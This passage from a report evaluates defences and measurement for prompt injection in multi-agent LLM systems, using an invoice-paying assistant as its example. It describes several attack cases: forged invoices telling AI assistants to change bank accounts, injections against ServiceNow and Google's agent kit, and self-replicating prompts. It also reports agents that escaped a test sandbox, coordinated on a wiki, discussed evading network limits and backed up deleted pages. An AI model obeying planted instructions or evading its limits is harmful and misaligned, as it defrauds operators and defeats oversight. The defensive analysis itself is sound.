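Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%, but the bottom row averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes. Either figure is a large improvement, and no single defence achieved it across all four columns.

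The result for signed messages is hard to explain. An email reader misled by a forged invoice will still sign its misleading report with a valid key. The paper credits signing with preventing attacks through three of the four routes between agents. The remaining route succeeded 28% of the time without signing, so even if signing stopped the other three completely, the average across all four would be 7%, not the reported 2.8%. Cleaning had no effect on attacks through messages between agents, which is also odd because it checks those messages.

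The measured delay was small. Signing adds 3 milliseconds per message and cleaning adds 12, so a run with 15 messages takes 225 milliseconds (4.7%) longer. False alarms may matter more. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and if that rate applies independently to each of 15 harmless messages, about 29% of runs will contain at least one false alarm.

These results come from one team, which tested one fixed set of hostile texts on three old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Attackers who can see whether a defence works will adjust their approach. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which such attackers got past leading defences more than 85% of the time.

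### Telling agents to be careful

Adding a security warning to every agent's instructions is the cheapest protection to try. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) gave every sub-agent of a coding assistant a warning of about 500 tokens. The failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60% across more than 150 single-message attacks, and from 75% (24 failures) to 46.88% (15 failures) across 32 multi-message attacks.

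An attacker who kept trying therefore still succeeded almost half the time, although it took more effort and more messages. Roshan and Nagesh found that successful attacks tended to be disguised as ordinary coding work. A warning cannot easily prevent such attacks, because the assistant has to accept coding work to be useful.

The benefit also depends on the model. Malla and Siby added security warnings in their comparison of single agents and web-browsing teams. In the attack that traps two agents in a loop of delegating to each other, warnings cut the crash rate from 100% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% with GPT-5.2 and from 58% to 42% with GPT-5.4. Each figure covers 12 trials, so each GPT team had only two fewer crashes, a difference that could be due to chance.

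The warnings protected single agents better than teams. They reduced the success rate of the session theft attack to zero for three of the four single agents but only one of the four teams. Warned single agents often avoided the hostile page, while warned teams visited it about as often as before. Malla and Siby suggest that each agent in a team knows too little about the whole task to recognise the danger early.

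Asking agents to plan before acting did not reliably help either. With planning, session theft against the GPT-5.2 team rose from 33% to 75%. In some runs, planning seemed to strengthen the agents' belief that the attacker's request was a genuine requirement.

A 500-token warning adds 10,000 input tokens over 20 calls, most of them billed at the lower cached price. That is cheap enough to make the warning worth including, but a company should not rely on it to protect its bank account.

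### Keeping the email reader away from the bank

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access that its job requires. An agent that reads email, for example, should have access to the mailbox but no login for the bank. Isolation also controls what information can pass between agents, tools and outside content. Jing and colleagues argue that software should enforce these boundaries, because an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it.

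Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of accounts-payable agents much like the invoice assistant. Every agent and tool ran as a separate program on seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. This one refused any call that the design did not allow. The email agent could read the mailbox and nothing else. One agent approved payments and another made them, so neither could pay a supplier alone.

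Alhindi then put a hostile email in the mailbox, containing a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The email agent could not make the change, but in 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator through another agent, and the coordinator could edit the list of accounts. It changed the account in seven runs. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

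Each agent in this team passed Meta's Rule of Two, a common safety test, when checked on its own. The rule allows an agent at most two of three things: exposure to text from outsiders, access to private data, and the power to make changes or send information out. Alhindi extended the rule to whole teams by tracing every path that text could take, including through shared records. A team fails if both untrusted text and private data can reach an agent with the power to act. By this test, four of the five agents were unsafe. Hostile text could reach the payment agent through notes another agent left in a shared ledger.

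The repair replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts fixed fields from a document. The parser returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The parser does not pass on account numbers, so a supplier that really has changed banks must tell the company some other way.

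This works because invoices have predictable fields. A team that summarises customers' complaints has to read the complaints themselves, so it would need a different fix, such as withholding private data or the ability to act from any agent the text can reach. The experiment also used only one hostile email and one older model, GPT-4o mini.

### How much does least privilege stop?

Alhindi also tested a single agent on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. The attack success rate was 48% when the agent could use every tool and 7% when the kernel allowed only the tools each task required.

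Part of that fall came from GPT-4o mini failing to carry out attacks rather than from the limits. To remove this effect, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that tried everything the attacker wanted. The kernel then stopped 73% of attacks. This result is a better guide to how well the limits would work against an attacker who fully controls an agent.

Every attack that got through used only tools that the user's own task needed. About half of those that still fooled the model used the payment tool to send money to the attacker. Least privilege has the same weakness in the invoice assistant, whose payments agent must be able to pay. The payment tool therefore needs its own rule, such as refusing payments to any account that an employee has not confirmed by phone.

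Limiting the agent's tools may have made it complete fewer tasks. Without an attack, it completed 58% of tasks with limited tools and 68% with all of them, but the test had only 37 tasks, too few to tell whether the limits caused the difference. Alhindi chose the permitted tools from a reference solution to each task. A company that sets permissions before it knows the task would probably allow more tools and stop fewer attacks.

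Any limit can also fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program that connected it to the outside. One reason to use seL4 is that mathematicians have proved that certain versions enforce their limits correctly, but those proofs do not cover Alhindi's prototype.

### When isolation stops the work

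Strict isolation can make a system perfectly secure but useless. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repairs, using bug reports that contained hostile instructions. In the strict design, the agent that read the report could not send any information to the agent that repaired the code. A middle option, Twin Agent, let the reading agent send hints of up to 100 characters, with a filter to block suspicious ones.

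They also used AgentDojo to compare Twin Agent, there with 200-character hints, with CaMeL, which mostly makes its plan before reading any outside text:

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict isolation | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
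| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

CaMeL completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues had allowed it fewer retries, but its developers reported only about 35%. Twin Agent did nearly as much useful work as the undefended agent, at about twice the cost per software repair. An attack designed specifically against it succeeded in 4.7% of attempts.

Twin Agent relies on the observation that misleading a strong model now usually takes a long message. This offers less protection for invoices, where an attacker may need to supply only one false fact. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so it would fit in a 100-character hint.

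Isolation can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) compared defences on AgentDojo and found that CaMeL and a similar design took 10 to 100 times as long as an undefended agent. Simple filters took about the same time as no defence, and sometimes less.

### What checking costs

Hagag and colleagues tested four kinds of defence in ORBIT, and none covered every threat. Their measurements also show that some defences can impair a system's ordinary work much more than others. One design used a second model to summarise tool results before the main agent saw them. On coding tasks, this lowered the share of problems solved by 9.2 percentage points, probably because the summaries lost useful details. A company using this design would face that loss every day, even when no one was attacking it.

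A monitor that judged each action separately cut the attack success rate of a compromised coding agent from 72% to 12%, but it wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually tried again, and their success on harmless tasks did not measurably change. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms but raised the attack success rate to 30%. Retrying may be harmless when an agent is editing code, but a company would not want an agent to keep rewording a bank transfer request until it passed the monitor.

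Checks on agents' memory can add little overhead. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measured four of them on conversations with no attacker. Cleaning stored text and checking its origin used no extra tokens, and all four checks together used 4.5% more. Defences that also repair memory add more overhead. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that its own method adds an average of 9.7 seconds and 1,598 tokens per task, compared with 24.3 seconds and 4,067 tokens for a method in which a model reviews and rewrites the stored text. Two simpler guards added less than two seconds and no tokens, but they protected less well than ExpGuard.

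Those 9.7 seconds would hardly matter to a company that pays invoices once a day. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for the invoice assistant, because each one may take up an employee's time. If 2% of 1,000 invoices a month need a manual check and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take over three hours a month. That is probably acceptable, but at a rate of 28% they would take nearly 47 hours.

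### Repairing the damage

Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery. For example, shutting down the email reader would stop an attack from spreading further, but the forged account number would still be in the supplier file.

Few published designs support recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information over time and found that only 27 offered a way to return to an earlier state. None of the reviewed works measures how well recovery works when one agent acts on authority delegated by another.

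A full repair has to reach everything that came from the bad information. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indexes, saved copies and permissions among the things that may need correction. It also notes that a repair can only cover the derived material that investigators have found. A record of each payment's inputs helps investigators find this material because it shows which files and decisions drew on the forged email.

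After restoring the supplier file from a backup, the company should also restart the affected agents with fresh contexts before letting them use the file. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) explains that false information can stay in an agent's context window after a database is restored. The agent may then write the wrong account number back into the clean file.

Actions outside the company are harder to reverse. A database technique called a saga pairs each step of a long process with another step that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that whoever authorizes an agent to spend money should decide at the same time how to remedy mistakes, so that the agent that discovers one does not have to invent a remedy. When permitting an agent to pay invoices, the finance director could, for example, name the employee who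 must ask the bank to recall a disputed transfer. A person still has to take over if the automatic remedy fails.

Running the task again can cause a duplicate payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent restored to an earlier point may write a slightly different request from the one it sent before. The bank's software could treat this as a new payment. The company can prevent this by giving each invoice a permanent payment number. Ordinary software attaches the number to every request for that invoice, and the bank uses it to reject duplicates.

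The same paper describes Cordon, a system that holds outgoing actions in a queue and checks them together before releasing them. For the invoice assistant, this could mean holding any payment to a new account for two days while an employee calls the supplier. The company might pay the supplier a little late, but it would not have to recover money it had already sent.

### Using fewer agents

Removing an agent is sometimes both safer and cheaper than protecting it. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, hostile text could no longer get in, and the team no longer needed a language model to read each email. Removing links between agents can have a similar effect. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) restricts which agents can influence each other through memory. In a small test, a team of eight agents used 28% to 35% fewer tokens with this defence than without any defence.

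Much of the invoice assistant's routine work needs no agent. A parser can extract the fields, a database query can find the purchase order, and a short program can check that the amounts match. The company could then use a single agent, with no access to the bank, to review invoices that do not match and recommend a decision to an employee. There would be no messages between agents to sign or clean, and although the agent could still be misled, it could not send money.

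A parser is less flexible than a language model and may fail on an unusual invoice that the model would have read easily, so somebody has to deal with the invoices it rejects. For a company with ten regular suppliers, this may take a few minutes a week. A company with thousands of suppliers, each using its own layout, may have a better case for keeping an agent that reads email, provided that software checks the agent's output and the agent cannot access the bank account.

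## How can an operator measure its real exposure?

An operator can measure its exposure by attacking a test copy of its system and recording how far each attack gets. It should also record how much ordinary work the system still completes and what each run costs. Published tests help an operator decide what to look for, but they seldom predict how often its own agents will fail.

### What published tests can show

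Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their review whose main purpose is to evaluate multi-agent security. Of these, 42 test an attack or a failure, and 16 of the 42 also test a defence. These works are good evidence that certain failures can happen, but weaker evidence that having several agents made the failures more likely.

In 21 of the works, the researchers could have tried the same attack on a single agent, but only six did. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team, though it might work just as well on one agent. In 36 works, some of them among the 21, the researchers studied something with no single-agent equivalent, such as collusion. Only 12 of the 36 clearly tested what happened when the relationship between the agents changed.

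The audit also found gaps in what researchers report. Only 18 of the works give the exact number of agents, and hardly any of the full traces show which events depended on which. Nearly all the tests used a fixed set of agents, so the results are little help to a company whose orchestrator creates agents during a run.

Thirteen of the works calculated their own attack success rates, but what they counted varied. Suppose an attacker sends ten forged invoices to the four-agent invoice assistant, each in a separate run. The payments agent pays two of them, and 12 of the 40 agents across the ten runs act on the false account number in some way. The success rate is 20% per run and 30% per agent. If the attacker needs only one payment, the campaign succeeded, so the rate per campaign is 100%. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the unit in the name of the measure, such as "per-run",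 and to define what counts as a success.

### Comparing the system with and without the interaction

To find out whether splitting the work makes fraud easier, the company could send the same forged invoices to its team of agents and to a single agent with the same model and tools. If the single agent pays 5% of them and the team pays 15%, the team is the riskier design for this attack.

To find out why, the company could change one thing at a time. For example, it could keep all four agents but stop the records agent from saving new account numbers in the supplier file. If the attack success rate falls from 15% to 4%, most of the successful attacks depended on that file. If the rate hardly changes, the false number is probably reaching the payments agent some other way, such as through the orchestrator's messages.

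The operator should test both versions on the same invoices, because some forgeries are more convincing than others. Hagag and colleagues do this in ORBIT wherever two set-ups can run the same tasks, and calculate the difference task by task so that neither design looks worse because of which tasks it was given.

Yang and colleagues also recommend recording the model, the settings, the state of the test environment and the version of the software that judges the outcome. If the success rate changes after a vendor updates a model, a company without these details cannot tell whether the new model or some other difference between the two tests caused it.

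### Where each attack stops

A single success rate does not show whether an attack failed at the mailbox or one step before the bank. The company can record this by checking each run for a few events on the way to the payment. Here are invented results for two designs, each tested with 100 forged invoices:

| Event | Design A | Design B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The email reader opens the forged invoice | 100 | 100 |
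| The email reader reports the new account number | 10 | 90 |
| The records agent saves it in the supplier file | 8 | 80 |
| The payments agent sends money to it | 4 | 4 |

Both designs have a 4% attack success rate. But Design B depends almost entirely on the check that stops the last step. If that check failed, as many as 80 payments could go to the attacker, compared with eight in Design A. Design B also leaves 80 false entries in the supplier file, which somebody has to find and correct even though most of them caused no payment.

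The events to record depend on the attack. For a leak of bank details, the company would check which agents received the details and whether any of them sent the details outside.

### Did the agent meet the hostile content?

An attack can also fail because the agent never encounters it. Malla and Siby therefore report an exposure rate (the share of runs in which the agent reached the attacker's material) and a success rate among those runs.

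In the session theft attack on GPT-5.2, the attacker obtained the login data in 61% of all runs, counting single agents and teams together. The rate was much higher, at 77%, among runs where the agents reached the hostile forum post. In 21% of runs, the agents never reached the post and gave no warning about it. Some single agents had given up when the checkout failed, and some teams had summarised the post without opening it.

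The company needs both figures because each has a different remedy. A better spam filter reduces the number of forged invoices that the email reader opens, but does not change what the agents do with the ones that get through.

Sometimes an agent avoids hostile content on purpose. Malla and Siby count a run as a successful defence if the agent stays away and warns the user, and as inconclusive if it never reaches the content and gives no warning.

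They also recorded whether agents told the user about an attack, which turned out to be separate from resisting it. GPT-5.4 resisted phishing in 57% of runs but warned the user in only 1%. A company whose agents resist silently may not learn that someone is targeting it. Agents can also warn the user and still lose the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave warnings in 94% of session theft runs and lost the data in 32%, so it must have done both in at least 26%.

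### How far an attack spreads

ORBIT measures spread with a number called propagation depth. A language model acting as judge reads the record of a run and gives each agent a score:

- 0 if the agent refused to take part in the attack
- 0.5 if it planned steps that would advance the attack but did not carry them out
- 1 if it carried out a harmful action

Propagation depth is the average of these scores. If one of the four agents in the invoice assistant carries out a harmful action, a second only plans one, and the other two refuse, the depth is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. ORBIT counts the attack as successful because at least one agent scored 1.

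If all four agents plan a harmful action and none carries it out, the depth is higher, at 0.5, but the attack has failed. An operator should therefore report both the success rate, which measures how often harm occurred, and the depth, which measures how many agents the attack influenced.

The average gives every agent the same weight, although an error by the payments agent costs far more than one by the email reader. It also falls when the company adds an agent that the attack does not affect. If the new contracts agent scores 0 in the example above, the depth drops from 0.375 to 0.3, even though the harm is the same.

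The scale is harder to apply to an agent that helps an attack without detecting it. A records agent that copies a false account number into the supplier file has neither refused anything nor planned any harm. The company has to decide how to score such cases before the test, or two people could get different results from the same run.

The judge makes mistakes too. When Hagag and colleagues compared its decisions with a person's on 100 runs, the two agreed on 91. A difference of a few percentage points between two designs could therefore come from the judge's errors. Checking the outcome directly is better where possible. Malla and Siby counted a phishing attack as fully successful only if the user's real username and password appeared in the attacker's log. For the invoice assistant, an operator can use a test bank account to check whether the money left.

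### Does the system still do its job?

A system that rejects every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. ORBIT therefore pairs each test under attack with a harmless test on the same set-up, and measures how much a defence reduces the share of harmless tasks the agents complete.

Suppose the invoice assistant handles 96 of 100 genuine invoices correctly without a defence and 90 with it. The defence lowers accuracy by six percentage points, so employees at a company with 1,000 genuine invoices a month would have about 60 more to sort out.

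The harmless tests should include some invoices from suppliers that really have changed banks. These look the most like the attack, so a defence is most likely to block them by mistake. A test that used only routine invoices could miss these errors.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the company sends its assistant 100 forged invoices and it pays none of them. The true success rate could still be about 3%.

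If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 3%, 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Researchers usually rule out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so if all 100 attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3%. For other numbers of attempts, this upper limit is about 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

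| Trials with no successful attack | Highest true rate still plausible |
| :- | :- |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matters for the published experiments. With ordinary instructions, Malla and Siby's single GPT-5.4 agent never gave away the password in 12 trials, but the true rate could still be over 20%. Hagag and colleagues report a range beside every rate for this reason. When one of their defences stopped all 160 malware requests, they reported that 0% got through, with a range of up to 2.3%. Their formula is slightly more cautious than the one used here.

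Whether a 3% rate is acceptable depends on how many attacks arrive. If the company receives 200 forged invoices a year for €4,800 each, it would expect to pay six of them and lose €28,800. If it receives two a year, the expected loss is €288.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same forged email 100 times gives a good estimate for that email but reveals little about others. A hundred different emails make a better test, though they may still be similar if one person wrote them all.

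The calculation also does not allow for an attacker who learns from failure. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attack texts and warn that this probably makes some defences look better than they are. A company that tests 1,000 emails from last year's frauds can be fairly confident about those frauds, but a new kind of email might succeed far more often than 0.3% of the time.

### Counting the cost of every agent

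Measuring cost sounds easier, but software can report a figure that leaves out most of the agents. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, describes three fields that appear at the end of a run:

| Field | What it covers |
| :- | :- |
| `usage` | Tokens used by the main agent only |
| `modelUsage` | Tokens used by the main agent and all its sub-agents, listed by model |
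| `total_cost_usd` | Estimated cost of the main agent and all its sub-agents |

Suppose the orchestrator uses 40,000 tokens and each of its three sub-agents uses 60,000. The `usage` field shows 40,000, while `modelUsage` shows the true total of 220,000. A company that relied on `usage` to compare this team with a single agent would put the team's cost at less than a fifth of the true figure.

`modelUsage` lists tokens by model, so it cannot show which agent used the most tokens if all of them run on the same model. If the email reader runs on a cheaper model than the others, its tokens appear separately.

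The dollar figure is an estimate that the software calculates from the price list included in the installed version, so it can be wrong if prices have changed since. Anthropic tells developers not to bill customers from the estimate and to use the account's billing records instead.

Adding up the reported costs of several runs can introduce other errors. When a program resumes an earlier session, current versions include the earlier spending in the new total. If the first call cost $2 and the second added $1, the second reports $3, and adding the two reports gives $5 instead of $3. Crashes can cause an undercount, because a crashed run may report a cost of zero. A company that includes these zeros when it averages its runs could underestimate what a run costs. If no earlier total survives, the developer can recover some of the main agent's token counts from its messages, but not those of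 its sub-agents.

### An Auditability Card for the invoice assistant

Whether the company could investigate a successful attack is harder to reduce to a number. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short form with one question for each of their five dimensions of auditability and a sixth about missing logs. This is how the company might have filled it in at the time of the March payment:

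| Question | Answer for the invoice assistant |
| :- | :- |
| Which actions does the system record? | Bank transfers, with the amount, account and time. Changes to the supplier file, without the reason for them. |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Completed steps. It leaves out retries, blocked attempts and approvals. |
| Which rules can someone check from the record? | The €5,000 limit. Nobody can check whether an employee confirmed a new account by phone, because the log has no field for it. |
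| How far back does responsibility go? | To the agent that delegated the task, but not to a person. |
| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing. An administrator can edit it without leaving a sign. |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The company can ask the bank for its records and search the mail server. It has no copy of the email reader's transcript after 30 days. |

The third and fourth answers would have shown the company in advance that it could not settle a dispute over who approved a payment. It could have fixed both gaps by adding fields for the approval and the approver.

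Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records on a scale from 0 to 3. The invoice assistant is at level 0, where anyone with access can change an entry without detection. Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Level 2 links each entry to the one before it, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without trusting the company's own system.

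An operator can check some of the answers by sampling. For example, one of the measures behind the card is the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility. If the company picks 50 payments at random and can trace 41 of them back to a person, its score is 82%. Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough. That probably depends on the size of the payments and the rules the company has to follow.

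The card works best for rules that software can check, such as a spending limit. It helps less with rules such as "do not reveal anything that could identify a customer", because deciding whether an agent broke them takes judgement.

### Tests on commercial products

Security companies have tried similar attacks on products sold to businesses. Their reports are mostly demonstrations, which show that an attack can work under stated conditions. A detection, by contrast, means that someone has found hostile text or unwanted behaviour in a system in real use. Neither proves harm, such as stolen data or lost money.

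*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building teams of agents. The researchers used a sample application that gives household energy advice, with a supervisor and three specialist agents. Acting as an ordinary user of the chatbot, they worked out how the application routed requests and what each specialist did, and sent instructions to the specialist of their choice.

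The agents revealed the gist of their instructions and the details of their tools, and one created a false support ticket asking for a refund. The researchers had left Amazon's built-in protection against such attacks off. When they turned it on, it stopped all the attacks, and they found no flaw in Bedrock. They ran the tests in their own accounts, so no customer lost anything. They did not test a single agent for comparison, and one with the same ticket tool might have created the same ticket.

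AppOmni tested an attack on ServiceNow's support-ticket software in which the agents' ability to recruit one another was central. A user with few permissions put hostile text in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. Together they copied a confidential ticket into one the attacker could see, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

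This was another confused deputy problem, because the agents used the administrator's permissions rather than those of the person who wrote the text. ServiceNow put agents in the same team and made them discoverable by default, so they could find each other. Aaron Costello, who did the research, said the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams by task and having a person approve each use of a powerful tool.

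A third demonstration took place in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes it as the first practical case of one agent being used to attack another in a production system. One agent in the repository read messages from anybody, while a second, with greater powers, was supposed to obey only the project's maintainers. But the first agent posted its comments with a trusted member's credentials, so hostile text could make it call the second.

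Antipov (2026) reports in *«Агент против агента»*, a Russian news report, that researchers showed an attacker could steal a credential for altering proposed code changes. A maintainer would still have had to accept any malicious change by hand. Google fixed the repository but paid no reward, because the attack depended on deceiving a person. Giving the public agent its own account would have prevented most of the attack.

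The OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards also lists this case, under the title *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026). The entry describes the researchers' findings and Google's response, but reports no theft by a criminal. Anyone who counts entries in such a database to estimate how often agents cause harm will therefore include some demonstrations.

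AI developers also publish demonstrations. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal testing system found hostile text that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulation.

Palo Alto Networks, AppOmni and Pillar Security, where Lisichkin works, sell security products or services. Unit 42's and AppOmni's reports advertise products meant to stop the attacks they describe. The findings can still be true, and responses from ServiceNow and Google support two of them. But a security company has more reason to publish attacks that worked than ones that failed, and neither Unit 42 nor AppOmni gives a success rate. An operator can use their reports to decide which settings to check, but not to estimate risk.

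### Incidents in the real world

The clearest confirmed case of agents affecting each other outside a test environment involved no external attacker. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used a German-language wiki to coordinate.

Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that four researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a little-used site called DSEWiki. The agents were apparently supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They first posted on DSEWiki on 24 May 2026, and from 16 June they were exchanging answers on a large scale. Agents that got a question early posted answers, which others used when they got the same question. They also discussed ways around the limits on their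 network access. When a moderator began deleting their pages, some agents made backup copies.

Interaction mattered here, because an agent working alone could not have got answers from the others. The researchers, who call their analysis preliminary, had only the public posts to work from and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. The known harm was modest, mainly unwanted pages on someone else's website and an unfair advantage on the tasks.

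The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did more damage. The agents had earlier used an unauthorised message board, so communication probably helped, but the order of events alone does not prove that the break-in depended on it.

In both incidents, a developer's own agents caused the trouble, so neither shows how often a stranger's email leads a company's agents to misuse their access. Two incidents could not establish that rate anyway, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without an incident. For the invoice assistant, the company would get better evidence from its own records of how many forged invoices arrive each month and how far each one gets.
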